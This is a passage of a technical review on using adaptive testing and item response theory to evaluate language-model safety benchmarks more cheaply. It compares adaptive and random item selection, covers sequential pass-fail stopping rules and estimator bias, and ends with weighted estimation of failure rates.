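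With ten adaptive items, the error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18 to 34 percent lower than with ten random ones. The rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94. Using ten items instead of a full benchmark saves 97 to 99 percent of the questions. The error of a simple random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so it would normally take roughly 15 to 23 random items to match the ten adaptive ones.

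The adaptive test's lead shrank quickly as the tests got longer. At 25 items its error was only 4 to 21 percent lower, so it was about as accurate as a test of 27 to 40 random items. By 50 items, random choice matched or beat it on five of the eight benchmarks. Both kinds of test were good by then, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 on seven of the eight.

Adaptive testing did better on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. With 25 items, its error was 22 percent lower than that of random choice, and random choice needed about 55 items to match it. For ranking, 25 adaptive items did as well as 75 to 100 random ones. Beyond 100 items, the two methods were indistinguishable. On the combined score, adaptive testing needed between a quarter and a half as many items as random choice, which is close to the usual figure for tests of people.

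The way Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined the benchmarks mattered more than the way they chose items. OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction to the other benchmarks, so they reversed its score before averaging. With 25 random items, that change alone raised the rank correlation with the full combined score from 0.65 to 0.82. None of the item-selection methods they tried improved on random choice by as much.

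### Tests of capability

Researchers have also built adaptive tests of capability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, which was calibrated on more than 3,000 models, a much larger sample than in any safety study. ATLAS adds a guessing parameter to each item, picks at random among the five most informative items to spread their use, and stops when the standard error falls below a set value. Every model gets between 30 and 500 items.

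On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 items in its pool, ATLAS used 41 items on average. Its θs differed from those based on the whole pool by an average of 0.157, against 0.240 for 100 random items. For raw accuracy the two approaches were about equal:

| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Average error in accuracy | Error with 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
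| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

With looser stopping rules, 30 to 37 items did nearly as well. Adaptive selection thus replaced 100 random items with 30 to 70 chosen ones.

These tests stopped at a reported standard error of 0.1, which should mean an average error of about 0.08. The actual average was twice that on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande. Some of the gap may arise because ATLAS estimates θ with one method during the test and another for the whole pool. But overestimated discriminations would also make the actual error larger than the reported one, and the gap occurred with more than ten times as many calibration models as any safety study has had.

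The other main system is Fluid Benchmarking, whose selection procedure Spagliardi and colleagues adapted for safety. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used it to follow six models through their initial training, evaluating each at 61 to 94 points. This is close to the ideal case for adaptive testing. A model early in training is little better than a random word predictor, while the finished model may answer most of the questions correctly, so the most informative items change almost completely during training.

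Fluid Benchmarking was tested on how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and on how much the score jumped around between neighbouring points in training. On the second measure, a steadily rising curve scores about 1. With ten items, the predicted rank was off by an average of 20.0 places for a fixed subset and 10.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. Against a fixed subset of 143 items, the errors were nearly equal (8.7 for the subset and 8.6 for Fluid Benchmarking), but the subset's curve was over three times as jumpy (17.9 against 5.5). On MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking beat random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth of the items.

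Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions to scoring by θ and the steadier curves to choosing items adaptively. Safety evaluators can therefore use a fixed set and still get the benefit of weighting items by their difficulty and discrimination.

### Why the advantage fades

Adaptive selection uses the most informative items first, and most pools have few of them. Suppose a pool has 1,000 items, all matched in difficulty to the model being tested. If 20 of them have a discrimination of 3 and the rest have 0.7, each of the 20 provides 2.25 units of information and each of the others about 0.12.

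An adaptive test of 20 items uses all the good ones and reaches a standard error of 0.15. Twenty random items typically include one good item or none, and their average information gives a standard error of 0.55. By 200 items, the adaptive test has had to add 180 weak items and the random test has picked up about four good ones, so their standard errors are 0.12 and 0.17 respectively. Spagliardi and colleagues give this explanation for why random choice had nearly caught up by about 50 items on AIR-Bench.

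This explains why random choice catches up, but not why it became more accurate than adaptive choice on SafetyBench and at 50 items in the other study. That probably happened because the two methods have different kinds of error. The average of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the benchmark's average, so it keeps improving as the sample grows. An adaptive test uses the fitted curves to convert a small, unrepresentative set of answers into a full score. If those curves are slightly wrong, more answers won't necessarily correct the score.

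Since scarce, highly discriminating items drive the early lead, the spread of discriminations ought to predict its size. Spagliardi and colleagues propose the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean, as a rule of thumb. On their six benchmarks it works only partly:

| Benchmark | Spread of discrimination | Adaptive minus random correlation at the first table's length |
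|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 0.97 | +0.04 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | −0.15 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | +0.17 |
| Anthropic red-team dialogues | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | +0.16 |

SimpleSafetyTests has the smallest spread and one of the largest gains. Test lengths differ between rows, which makes them harder to compare, and SafetyBench showed a large gain at 19 items. Even so, the spread doesn't separate the benchmarks where adaptive testing helped from those where it didn't. The two largest spreads come from the benchmarks with only 29 models, so estimation error may account for part of them. A trial on held-out models that compares adaptive selection with random selection is a better guide than the spread to whether adaptive testing will help.

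### How good random subsets are

One study of fixed subsets helps to explain why random choice is hard to beat. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared random samples with subsets chosen by more elaborate methods on 70 benchmarks of text, images and agent tasks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from a random 20 percent of the items differed from the full score by 2.11 points on average. The difference was 2.26 points for tinyBenchmarks, the best-known method based on item response theory, and 2.02 for the strongest earlier method. When the researchers chose subsets using older models and tested them on newer ones, all the earlier methods that learned from past results did worse than random choice.

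Their mathematics also shows a weakness of random subsets. Language models tend to fail the same items, so a sample that happens to be easy for one model is easy for most. Most draws are good, but an occasional unlucky one shifts the models' scores together, and testing more models doesn't average out the error.

The proposed remedy, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which five inexpensive models' average scores are closest to their averages on a larger sample. It cut the 2.11 points to 1.73. The main experiments show that a simple fix can make the random baseline stronger than the one in the safety studies. They included no adaptive tests, so they don't show that random choice beats adaptive testing.

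A shift shared by all the models' scores does little harm to their ranking, provided every model answers the same items. Suppose two models each pass 80 percent of a large pool, and their results on individual items correlate at 0.5. With 100 random items each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.7 points if the models get different items and 4.0 points if they get the same ones.

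Comparing models of similar accuracy takes many items, however the items are chosen. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten items, no method met this standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Telling similar models apart often took 250 items, and at that size random selection was competitive with the other methods. With 25 items, 51 percent of pairs of models with about 8 billion parameters fell below the 80 percent standard.

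Yauney and colleagues tested fixed subsets, but the information formula sets a similar limit for adaptive tests. Suppose the items are ideal, with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty that always matches the model. To separate two models by two standard errors, each must answer 32 items if their θs are half a unit apart. If their θs are a fifth of a unit apart, each must answer 200, which is more such items than many safety pools contain.

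### When a fixed short test is enough

A fixed short test gives every model the same well-chosen items. One set can suit all the models if they are similarly safe. If their safety varies widely, the test has to include items across a wide range of difficulty, and many of those items will provide little information about any given model. In the first table in this section, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1.0 unit of information about a model whose safety level matches the item's difficulty, but only 0.07 about a model two units away.

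Spagliardi and colleagues tried several ways of building such a set. The simplest adds up each item's information over all the calibration models and takes the items with the highest totals. On the Anthropic dialogues, its correlation at 51 items was only 0.68, against 0.91 for the adaptive test. Ranking items this way can keep adding items that measure the same models well and neglect other models.

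Their better method builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of all the models' standard errors, given the items already in the set. That raised the correlation on the Anthropic dialogues to 0.87. On AIR-Bench it reached 0.88 with 6 items and 0.95 with 38, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 for the adaptive test. Excluding AIR-Bench and HarmBench, the fixed sets saved 80 to 92 percent of the items, nearly as much as the adaptive tests.

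Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built one fixed test of 25 items for each of their three factors, 75 items in all. The gains over random items varied a good deal:

| Factor | Error, fixed test | Error, random items | Rank correlation, fixed test | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
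| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selecting items brought little benefit for contextual harm, but keeping the factors separate did help. When one pooled test covered all the benchmarks with the same number of items, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

A fixed test also lets evaluators send all the items at once, whereas an adaptive test must wait for each reply and verdict before choosing the next item. Anyone can rerun the same fixed set and compare models' plain pass rates directly. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when the main concern is accuracy for a given number of items, and fixed sets when comparability and simplicity matter more. For a group of released chat models that all refuse most harmful requests, their results and those on random subsets suggest starting with a fixed set. Adaptive testing is more useful when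 models differ widely, as they do during training, or when each answer is so expensive that ten fewer would matter.

### Stopping early at a pass-fail gate

A test can stop as soon as the pass-fail result is clear, even if θ is still uncertain. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

The evaluator first picks two trait levels, one below the cutoff at which a model should fail and one above it at which a model should pass. Models between the two levels may pass or fail. After each answer, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable the answers so far are at the higher level than at the lower one. This likelihood ratio starts at 1, rises with each safe answer and falls with each unsafe one.

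Two thresholds determine when to stop. Let α be the acceptable chance of passing a model at the lower level, and β the acceptable chance of failing one at the higher level. The model passes when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and fails when it drops to β/(1 − α). Otherwise the test continues. With both error rates at 5 percent, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

The upper threshold limits mistaken passes because every series of answers that ends in a pass is at least 19 times as probable at the higher level as at the lower. A model at the lower level is therefore at most one-nineteenth as likely to pass as a model at the higher level, so its chance of passing is at most about 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to the lower threshold, with the two levels swapped.

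Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty equal to the cutoff, and the two levels lie half a unit above and half a unit below the cutoff. A model at the higher level answers safely 73 percent of the time, and a model at the lower level 27 percent. Each safe answer multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and each unsafe answer divides it by 2.7. The model passes once it has three more safe answers than unsafe ones, and fails once it has three fewer.

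An adaptive test needs about six items on average for a model at either level, while a fixed test needs 11 to keep the error rate below 5 percent. The adaptive test needs between three and four items for a model 1.5 units above the cutoff, and nine for one exactly at the cutoff. With a discrimination of 1, the average rises to 22 at the higher of the two levels and to 36 at the cutoff.

For a safety gate, passing an unsafe model is usually the worse mistake. Setting α to 1 percent and β to 10 percent moves the thresholds to 90 and about 1/10. In the example, a model would then need five more safe answers than unsafe ones to pass, but would still fail with three more unsafe answers than safe ones.

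A gate can use the same items in the same order for every model and vary only the stopping point, because the most useful items are those near the cutoff, whatever the model's own level. Evaluators need a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. If they check an ordinary 95 percent interval after every answer and stop when it clears the cutoff, each check is another chance to stop on a lucky run, and the real error rate rises above 5 percent. Wald's thresholds account for the repeated checks, but only if the item parameters are right.

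The number of questions saved depends on how clear the result is. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, point out that sequential methods may need almost the full benchmark when two models are close. Testing for rare failures also takes many prompts. Suppose a gate should pass models that fail on 0.5 percent of randomly drawn prompts and stop those that fail on 2 percent. With 5 percent error rates, a model needs 194 safe replies to pass if it gives no unsafe ones, and each unsafe reply adds about 91 to that number. Neither of the two safety studies tried a pass-fail rule, so they don't provide an estimate of how many questions a safety gate would save in practice.

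### What the savings figures leave out

The percentages count only the items that a new model answers after calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues took the answers for four of their benchmarks from a public leaderboard, so calibrating on those took almost no effort. An evaluator who had to collect the answers for AIR-Bench would need to run the full benchmark on 82 models to match their calibration. Each adaptive test afterwards saves almost one full run, so the evaluator would have to test about 82 new models to save as many runs as calibration used. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that running a benchmark in full may be better if evaluators will use it only once or a few times.

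Running a full benchmark can be cheap. In one study, collecting answers to SafetyBench and WMDP from 29 models took one day and cost about $100, or less than $4 per model for more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Cutting that by 90 percent would save only about $90. Choosing items is more worthwhile when a human expert has to judge each reply, or when an item is a long task for an AI agent. Ling and colleagues' survey recommends reporting the number of items, model calls, judge calls, human reviews and elapsed time separately, because a method can reduce one and increase another.

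Calibrations also become less accurate for newer models. Li and colleagues calibrated the science benchmark ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested ATLAS on 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in θ was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The error in accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2. These increases are tolerable, but evaluators usually want to test the newest models, so the results on later models are a better guide to practice than those from random splits. Neither safety study reports a test on models released after those used for calibration.

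Finally, all the safety results measure how well a short test reproduces a longer one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether the longer benchmark predicts a model's safety in deployment. Hofmann and colleagues checked whether their results carried over to another benchmark of the same ability. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped that check because they saw no single ability shared by safety benchmarks, which cover very different harms. Evidence about deployment would require comparing benchmark scores with how the same models behave in use, which neither safety study did.

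## Where bias enters the trait estimate

An adaptive test matches its items to each model, so the share of safe answers is almost useless for measuring how safe a model is. Models with θs of 0 and 2 may both answer half of their items safely. But on the same item, with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the first would answer safely 50 percent of the time and the second 88 percent.

In a short test, the share of correct answers may be far from half. Hirose found that only 35 percent of 138,143 answers from the Japanese mathematics practice system were correct, ranging from 14 percent in probability and statistics to 42 percent in calculus. Sessions of five or seven questions were too short for the difficulty to settle at each student's level. A raw rate therefore also reflects where the test started, how long it ran and which items the pool contained.

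Evaluators have to compare models by θ instead. Choosing items based on earlier answers need not bias θ too, because the choice of items cancels out of the usual estimates.

### Why the choice of items cancels out

The likelihood of a given θ is the probability of the observed answers if that θ were the true one. In an adaptive test, each step contributes two factors:

P(record | θ) = product over all steps of P(item | earlier answers) × P(answer | item, θ)

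Each item contributes two factors to the likelihood of a trait value θ. The first is the probability that the program picks the item, and the second is the probability of the answer, which comes from the item's S-shaped curve. The program picks items using only the earlier answers, so the first factor is the same for every θ and doesn't affect which θ has the highest likelihood. The analyst can leave it out and score the answers as if the tester had fixed the items in advance. The same applies to Bayesian estimates, which multiply the likelihood by a prior.

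Statisticians call such a selection process ignorable. The term comes from Rubin's 1976 theory of missing data, which *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) applies to adaptive tests. The missing data are the answers to items the model never received. They are "missing at random" if the decision to skip an item depended only on answers the tester had already seen, and "missing completely at random" if it didn't depend on any answers. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) showed that adaptive tests with known item parameters meet the first condition but not the second. The first is enough for likelihood and Bayesian estimates of θ, but methods based on how a statistic would vary over repeated tests need the second.

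Adaptive selection is consistent with the assumption that, for a given θ, the answer to one item gives no information about the answer to another, though it seems to violate it. Suppose a test opens with item A, then gives item B after an unsafe answer and item C after a safe one. If a model has an even chance of passing each item, the usual formula gives a one-in-four chance that it passes both A and B, but the test never produces that pattern because only models that fail A receive B. *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) resolves the paradox by including item selection in the notation. The answer to A affects only whether the model receives B, and a model that receives B still has an even chance of passing it.

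The argument fails if the evaluator decides which answers to leave out based on the answers themselves. Suppose a model answers ten items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and seven of the answers are refusals, which count as safe. The maximum-likelihood estimate is ln(7/3), or 0.85. If three of those refusals are empty replies and the evaluator's software discards them as technical errors, four safe answers out of seven remain, and the estimate falls to 0.29. Mislevy and Wu discuss similar problems in human testing, such as questions that test-takers skip or run out of time to answer.

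### Whether the estimate converges

Ignorability doesn't guarantee that the estimate approaches the true θ as the test goes on. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, worked out when it does, assuming an unlimited pool with items at every difficulty. If every item has a discrimination of 1 and the program always picks one whose difficulty equals the current estimate, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges on the true θ. Its standard error after n items is about 2/√n (0.2 after 100 items), the smallest that such items allow.

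When discriminations vary, the proof requires them to stay between fixed limits. Without a lower limit, the items could have discriminations of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and even an endless test would provide less than half a unit of information in total. Without an upper limit, an early error can become permanent. In Chang and Ying's counterexample, the discriminations are 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on. The test starts well below the model's true θ, and the model begins with a long run of unlucky failures. Each later answer then moves the estimate so little that even an endless series of passes leaves it more than one unit too low.

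No real pool contains such items, but Chang and Ying conclude from the example that a test should begin with items of low discrimination. An item with a discrimination of 3 provides 2.25 units of information about a model whose trait level equals the item's difficulty, but only 0.02 about a model two units away. An item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 and 0.10. The first estimate can easily be two units off, so the less discriminating item is the safer choice at the start. The usual maximum-information rule starts with highly discriminating items instead.

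An unlucky early failure can distort the estimate in ordinary pools as well. A model with a θ of 2 has a 12 percent chance of failing an opening item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. With a standard normal prior, that failure lowers the estimate from 0 to −0.40. If the next two items also have a discrimination of 1 and match the current estimate, two safe answers raise it to only 0.22, whereas three safe answers from the start would have raised it to 1.04. A long test corrects this error, but a ten-item test may end before the estimate recovers.

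### The outward bias of maximum likelihood

An estimator that converges in a long test can still be biased in a short one, meaning that its average estimate over many tests of the same model would differ from the model's true θ. Ignorability doesn't rule out this bias, because it concerns only how to interpret the one set of answers the evaluator has.

Maximum likelihood estimates are, on average, too far from the middle of the scale. Suppose a model passes 17 of 20 items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, which gives an estimate of 1.73. One more pass would raise the estimate by 0.46, while one fewer would lower it by only 0.35. Good luck therefore moves a safe model's estimate further than bad luck does, so the average estimate is too high for a safe model and, by the same reasoning, too low for an unsafe one.

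Lord (1983), in *Unbiased Estimators of Ability Parameters, of Their Variance*, derived a formula for the size of this bias. For items with a discrimination of 1, it is approximately

bias = −J / (2I²), where I = Σ P(1 − P) and J = Σ P(1 − P)(1 − 2P)

The bias is positive when a model is likely to pass most of its items, since 1 − 2P is then negative, and zero when every item is at the model's level, where P is one half. An adaptive test with a good pool should therefore have little of this bias, although Lord's formula treats the items as fixed in advance. The bias grows when the pool runs out of items at the model's level.

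Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, calculated the bias exactly for a fixed 25-item test with difficulties spaced evenly between −2.4 and 2.4. The bias was less than 0.1 for test-takers within two units of the centre and reached 0.23 at a θ of 3.6. The standard error was about 0.5 over most of the range, so for a single test-taker the bias was much smaller than the noise. Linacre had to substitute finite values for the two extreme scores, whose maximum-likelihood estimates are infinite.

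The standard correction comes from Warm (1989), in *Weighted likelihood estimation of ability in item response theory*. Warm's estimator weights the likelihood to remove the main part of the bias, and in long tests it has the same variance as maximum likelihood. Linacre found that the correction worked for tests of seven items or more. When all the items have a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, the correction is equivalent to adding half a safe answer and half an unsafe one to the record. Ten safe answers out of ten then count as 10.5 safe and 0.5 unsafe, which gives a finite estimate of 3.0 for items with a difficulty of 0.

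### Shrinkage towards the average

The standard normal prior keeps the estimates of Spagliardi and colleagues finite, but it also biases them toward zero. Li and colleagues use a prior too, but they average the possible values of θ, weighted by their probability given the answers, instead of taking the single most probable value. The result is called the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, a study of medical questions, uses the same estimate with a standard normal prior.

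A standard normal prior acts roughly like an extra measurement of 0 that carries one unit of information. If the answers carry I units and point to θ on average, the combined estimate is about

θ × I / (I + 1)

For a model with a θ of 2, the average estimate is 1.6 when the answers carry 4 units of information and 1.82 when they carry 10. Two identical models would therefore get different scores if one had a longer test. A less safe model can also outscore a safer one. A model with a θ of 1.8 and 10 units of information scores 1.64 on average, while a model with a θ of 2 and 4 units averages 1.6.

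Shrinkage differs between models even when they all get the same number of items. A fixed number of items gives more information about models in the range where the pool has many discriminating items than about models outside it, so shrinkage is strongest for the models whose scores are furthest from the average. It is more worrying at the low end of the scale, because a reckless model with a θ of −2 and 4 units of information will score −1.6 and look safer than it is.

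Shrinkage is useful because it reduces the average squared error over the population of models. If the prior is right, models estimated at 1.6 have an average θ of 1.6, even though models with a θ of 2 are estimated below 2 on average. Evaluators should therefore accept shrinkage when they want the best guess about an unknown model, but be more wary of it when they want to know how far a particular model is from the average.

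In *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, Bock and Mislevy (1982) examined bias in simulated adaptive tests. When tests ended at a posterior standard deviation of 0.3, or about 10 units of information, the estimates rose by about 0.9 for each unit of true ability. They put the bias at no more than about 0.1 for 95 percent of the population and called it negligible. But a slope of 0.9 implies a bias of about 0.2 at a θ of 2, which is as large as many differences that evaluators want to detect.

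They note that dividing an estimate's distance from the population mean by the reliability, here about 0.9, would remove most of the bias but increase the average squared error. They consider this unnecessary if the tester uses the same prior for everyone and measures everyone with the same precision. Two people at the same trait level then have the same bias, so choosing the higher score is fair.

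The first condition rules out centring the prior for a new model on the scores of its developer's earlier models. With 4 units of information, moving the centre of the prior from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 0.2 for the same answers. Such a prior may improve the estimate for a single model, but it gives developers credit for their past record in what is supposed to be a test of the new model.

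Shrinkage matters much less in long or highly informative tests. Li and colleagues' adaptive tests on HellaSwag ended with about 100 units of information, where shrinkage towards a standard normal prior would move a θ of 2 by only about 0.02. Their errors exceeded the reported standard error, but their use of a different estimator, Warm's, to score the whole pool is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

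### Stopping at a target precision

Testing every model to the same standard error seems to satisfy the second condition, but a test may run very long at the extremes of difficulty, where real pools have fewer items. In Bock and Mislevy's simulations, about half the tests reached a posterior standard deviation of 0.3 within 24 items and all of them did within 38, but those simulations always had an item of ideal difficulty available.

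Testers therefore set a maximum length. *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses*, a simulation study of adaptive tests, ended each test at a standard error of 0.3 or after 100 items, and Li and colleagues set a limit of 500 items. If a model reaches the limit before the target standard error, its score is based on less information and shrinks more.

The rule can also introduce its own bias because the program calculates the standard error at the current estimate, not at the true θ. Suppose a model has answered 20 items, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. The standard error from the items alone is 0.30 if the model's current estimate is 0, but 0.39 if the estimate is 1. If the target is 0.30 and the true θ is 0.5, the test stops when bad luck has lowered the estimate to 0 and continues when good luck has raised it to 1. More items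 can then correct the high estimate, but the low one becomes the final score. Tests tend to end when the estimate is in the range that the pool covers best.

Bock and Mislevy describe a related effect. A test usually starts at the average, so the estimates for an extreme test-taker approach the true value from the average and tend to be somewhat short of it when the test reaches its target. None of this contradicts ignorability, because the decision to stop depends only on answers already recorded and so doesn't change the likelihood of the final record. The bias appears only in the average over many tests.

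Standard errors from different systems may not be comparable either. Spagliardi and colleagues count the prior as one unit of information, so their standard error is 1/√(I + 1), where I is the information from the answers. Li and colleagues leave out the prior and use 1/√I. A target of 0.5 therefore requires 3 units of information from the answers under the first formula and 4 under the second. The difference is largest when the answers provide little information. Ten highly discriminating items that are two units too easy for a model leave a standard error of 0.77 by the first formula and 1.19 by the second. Most of the apparent precision of the 0.77 figure comes from the prior.

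### Miscalibrated items

All these biases fade as a test collects more information, but bias from errors in the item parameters does not. The response curve depends on the difference between θ and the item's difficulty, so if the difficulties of all the items a model receives are 0.5 too high, its maximum-likelihood estimate will also be 0.5 too high. With 64 well-matched items that have a discrimination of 2, the standard error is 0.125, so the estimate is off by four standard errors even though the program reports high precision.

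In an adaptive test, errors in the estimated difficulty of items can bias comparisons between models, because cautious models get hard items and reckless ones get easy items. If calibration has overestimated the difficulty of the hard items by 0.5 and got the easy ones right, the trait estimates will be 0.5 too high for the cautious models and unaffected for the reckless ones. This could easily happen, because the estimated difficulty of a very hard item depends on the few models that passed it. In a fixed test, every model gets the same items, so the error would affect them all and largely preserve their ranking.

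Independent errors in item difficulty are less serious than errors that many items share. If each difficulty has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the errors largely cancel over 16 equally informative items and move the score by about 0.08. But if, for example, the judge has become stricter since calibration, every item is harder than its listed difficulty, and every newly tested model looks less safe than it would have before. Adaptive selection also tends to pick items whose discriminations are overestimated, which makes the reported standard error too small.

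Ignorability does not help here because it assumes that the response model is correct. Adaptive data also make that assumption harder to check. A common check compares how many models pass both items of a pair with the number the response model predicts. In the earlier example, the response model would predict that some models pass both A and B, but the observed count would be zero, so the check would indicate a violation even if the response model were perfect. Van Rijn and colleagues show that such checks must be adjusted for the rules that decide who gets which item, and that more complicated rules require more complicated adjustments. Their adjusted check had a satisfactory false-alarm rate in simulations, but they developed it for tests that adapt in a few large stages. For language models, a panel that answers the whole item pool for recalibration would also provide complete data for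 checking the response model's fit.

### Models near the ceiling

Many current models pass almost every item in some safety pools, so no available item is hard enough to measure them well. Suppose the hardest items in a pool have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and a model answers every one it receives safely. Its score then depends entirely on the estimator and the number of items:

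| Items, all answered safely | Maximum likelihood | Warm's estimator | Most probable θ, standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Infinite | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 20 | Infinite | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | Infinite | 5.3 | 3.4 |

A model with a θ of 4 would pass all 20 such items in about 70 percent of tests, and one with a θ of 6 would do so in about 95 percent. Both would usually get the same score, and a longer test could raise either model's score.

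In a real case, the Anthropic red-team dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06 among the 67 models with safety scores above 0.95. They present this as an advantage of θ, since it can differ by nearly five units between models with scores as similar as 0.957 and 0.999. They report an even larger separation on HarmBench, where 19 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00.

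The order of two such models is well supported. Out of 1,000 dialogues, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and a score of 0.999 means one. But this order is already clear from the raw counts, and ranking by θ gives nearly the same order as ranking by raw score on all six benchmarks (a rank correlation of at least 0.97).

Much of the distance between the two models' trait estimates comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The natural logarithm of the odds of a safe answer is 3.1 for the first model and 6.9 for the second, so converting the raw scores to log-odds puts them 3.8 units apart without any information about individual items. For items with a discrimination of 1, one unit of log-odds equals one unit of θ.

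This scale also magnifies the effect of chance on near-perfect scores. A second unsafe answer would lower the better model's log-odds by 0.7, while a 44th would lower the other model's by only 0.02. If the dialogues were a random sample of possible ones, a 95 percent interval would run from 5.2 to 10.6 for the better model and from 2.8 to 3.4 for the other. The data clearly show which model is safer on these dialogues, but the gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 units. A judge that wrongly marked one safe reply in 1,000 as unsafe could also lower a perfect score to 0.999.

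The prior also fits these models poorly. A standard normal distribution puts 12 percent of models above 1.19 and fewer than one in a billion above 6, but at least 87 percent of the 77 models were at or above 1.19. On this benchmark, the average model's θ is therefore not 0, and a gap of five units is not five standard deviations. One likely reason is that the calibration used priors centred on 0 for both θ and difficulty. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, the θs must lie well above the difficulties, and the program can separate them by raising the θs as well as lowering the difficulties.

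The highest score is itself a compromise between the answers and the prior. The most probable θ satisfies

θ = Σ a(x − P)

where x is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. If every discrimination were 1, a θ of 6.06 would require the curves to predict about six more unsafe answers than the model gave, or about seven for a model that gave one. A wider prior would have produced a higher θ from the same answers. The exact value of 6.06 therefore depends heavily on the prior and on the assumption that the curves keep their logistic shape in a region where models almost never fail.

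Evaluators could test how much of the spread is real by splitting the dialogues at random into two halves, estimating θ from each half, and checking whether the top models stay equally far apart. Evaluators would need harder items, which the top models sometimes fail, to measure those models better. Without such items, evaluators can compare the top models more reliably by the number of unsafe answers, with its margin of error, than by the distance between their θs.

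## Estimating a failure rate from prompts chosen adaptively

A trait estimate compares a model with the models used for calibration, but a regulator or developer may care more about how often the model fails. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), for example, treats certification as a test of whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold. A failure rate can also be used to estimate the number of incidents. At 2 percent, a million requests like the ones tested would produce about 20,000 unsafe replies.

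Evaluators can calculate an expected failure rate from θ and the calibrated items, but the result depends on the fitted curves being right. A method from survey statistics needs neither curves nor a panel of other models. The tester picks prompts at random with known probabilities, which may be unequal, and then weights the results to correct for any differences in probability.

### Correcting a skewed sample

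Suppose a model fails 20 prompts in a pool of 1,000. A classifier that uses little compute flags 100 prompts as risky, and 15 of the 20 failures are among them. The model therefore fails 15 percent of the flagged prompts and 0.56 percent of the other 900.

An evaluator who can afford 100 tests draws 50 prompts at random from each group. On average, the flagged prompts yield 7.5 failures and the unflagged ones 0.28, so the raw failure rate is 7.8 percent, almost four times the true rate. To correct it, the evaluator multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of the pool:

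0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 0.56% = 2%

In effect, each flagged prompt tested stands for two prompts in the pool, and each unflagged one stands for 18. Any split between the groups gives the right average after weighting, but some splits are more precise than others:

| Prompts tested | Average raw rate | Average weighted rate | Standard deviation of weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the whole pool | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.33 points |
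| 10 flagged, 90 unflagged | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.27 points |
| 35 flagged, 65 unflagged | 5.6% | 2.0% | 0.94 points |
| 50 flagged, 50 unflagged | 7.8% | 2.0% | 0.99 points |
| 90 flagged, 10 unflagged | 13.6% | 2.0% | 2.11 points |

The even split gives an estimate as precise as one from about 168 prompts drawn from the whole pool. The split in the last row finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate, because each of its ten unflagged prompts represents 90 in the pool.

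Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 13 ways of selecting test cases on 17 models fine-tuned to classify computer code. They similarly found that measures of a model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while measures based on its internal representations were more robust for estimating accuracy.

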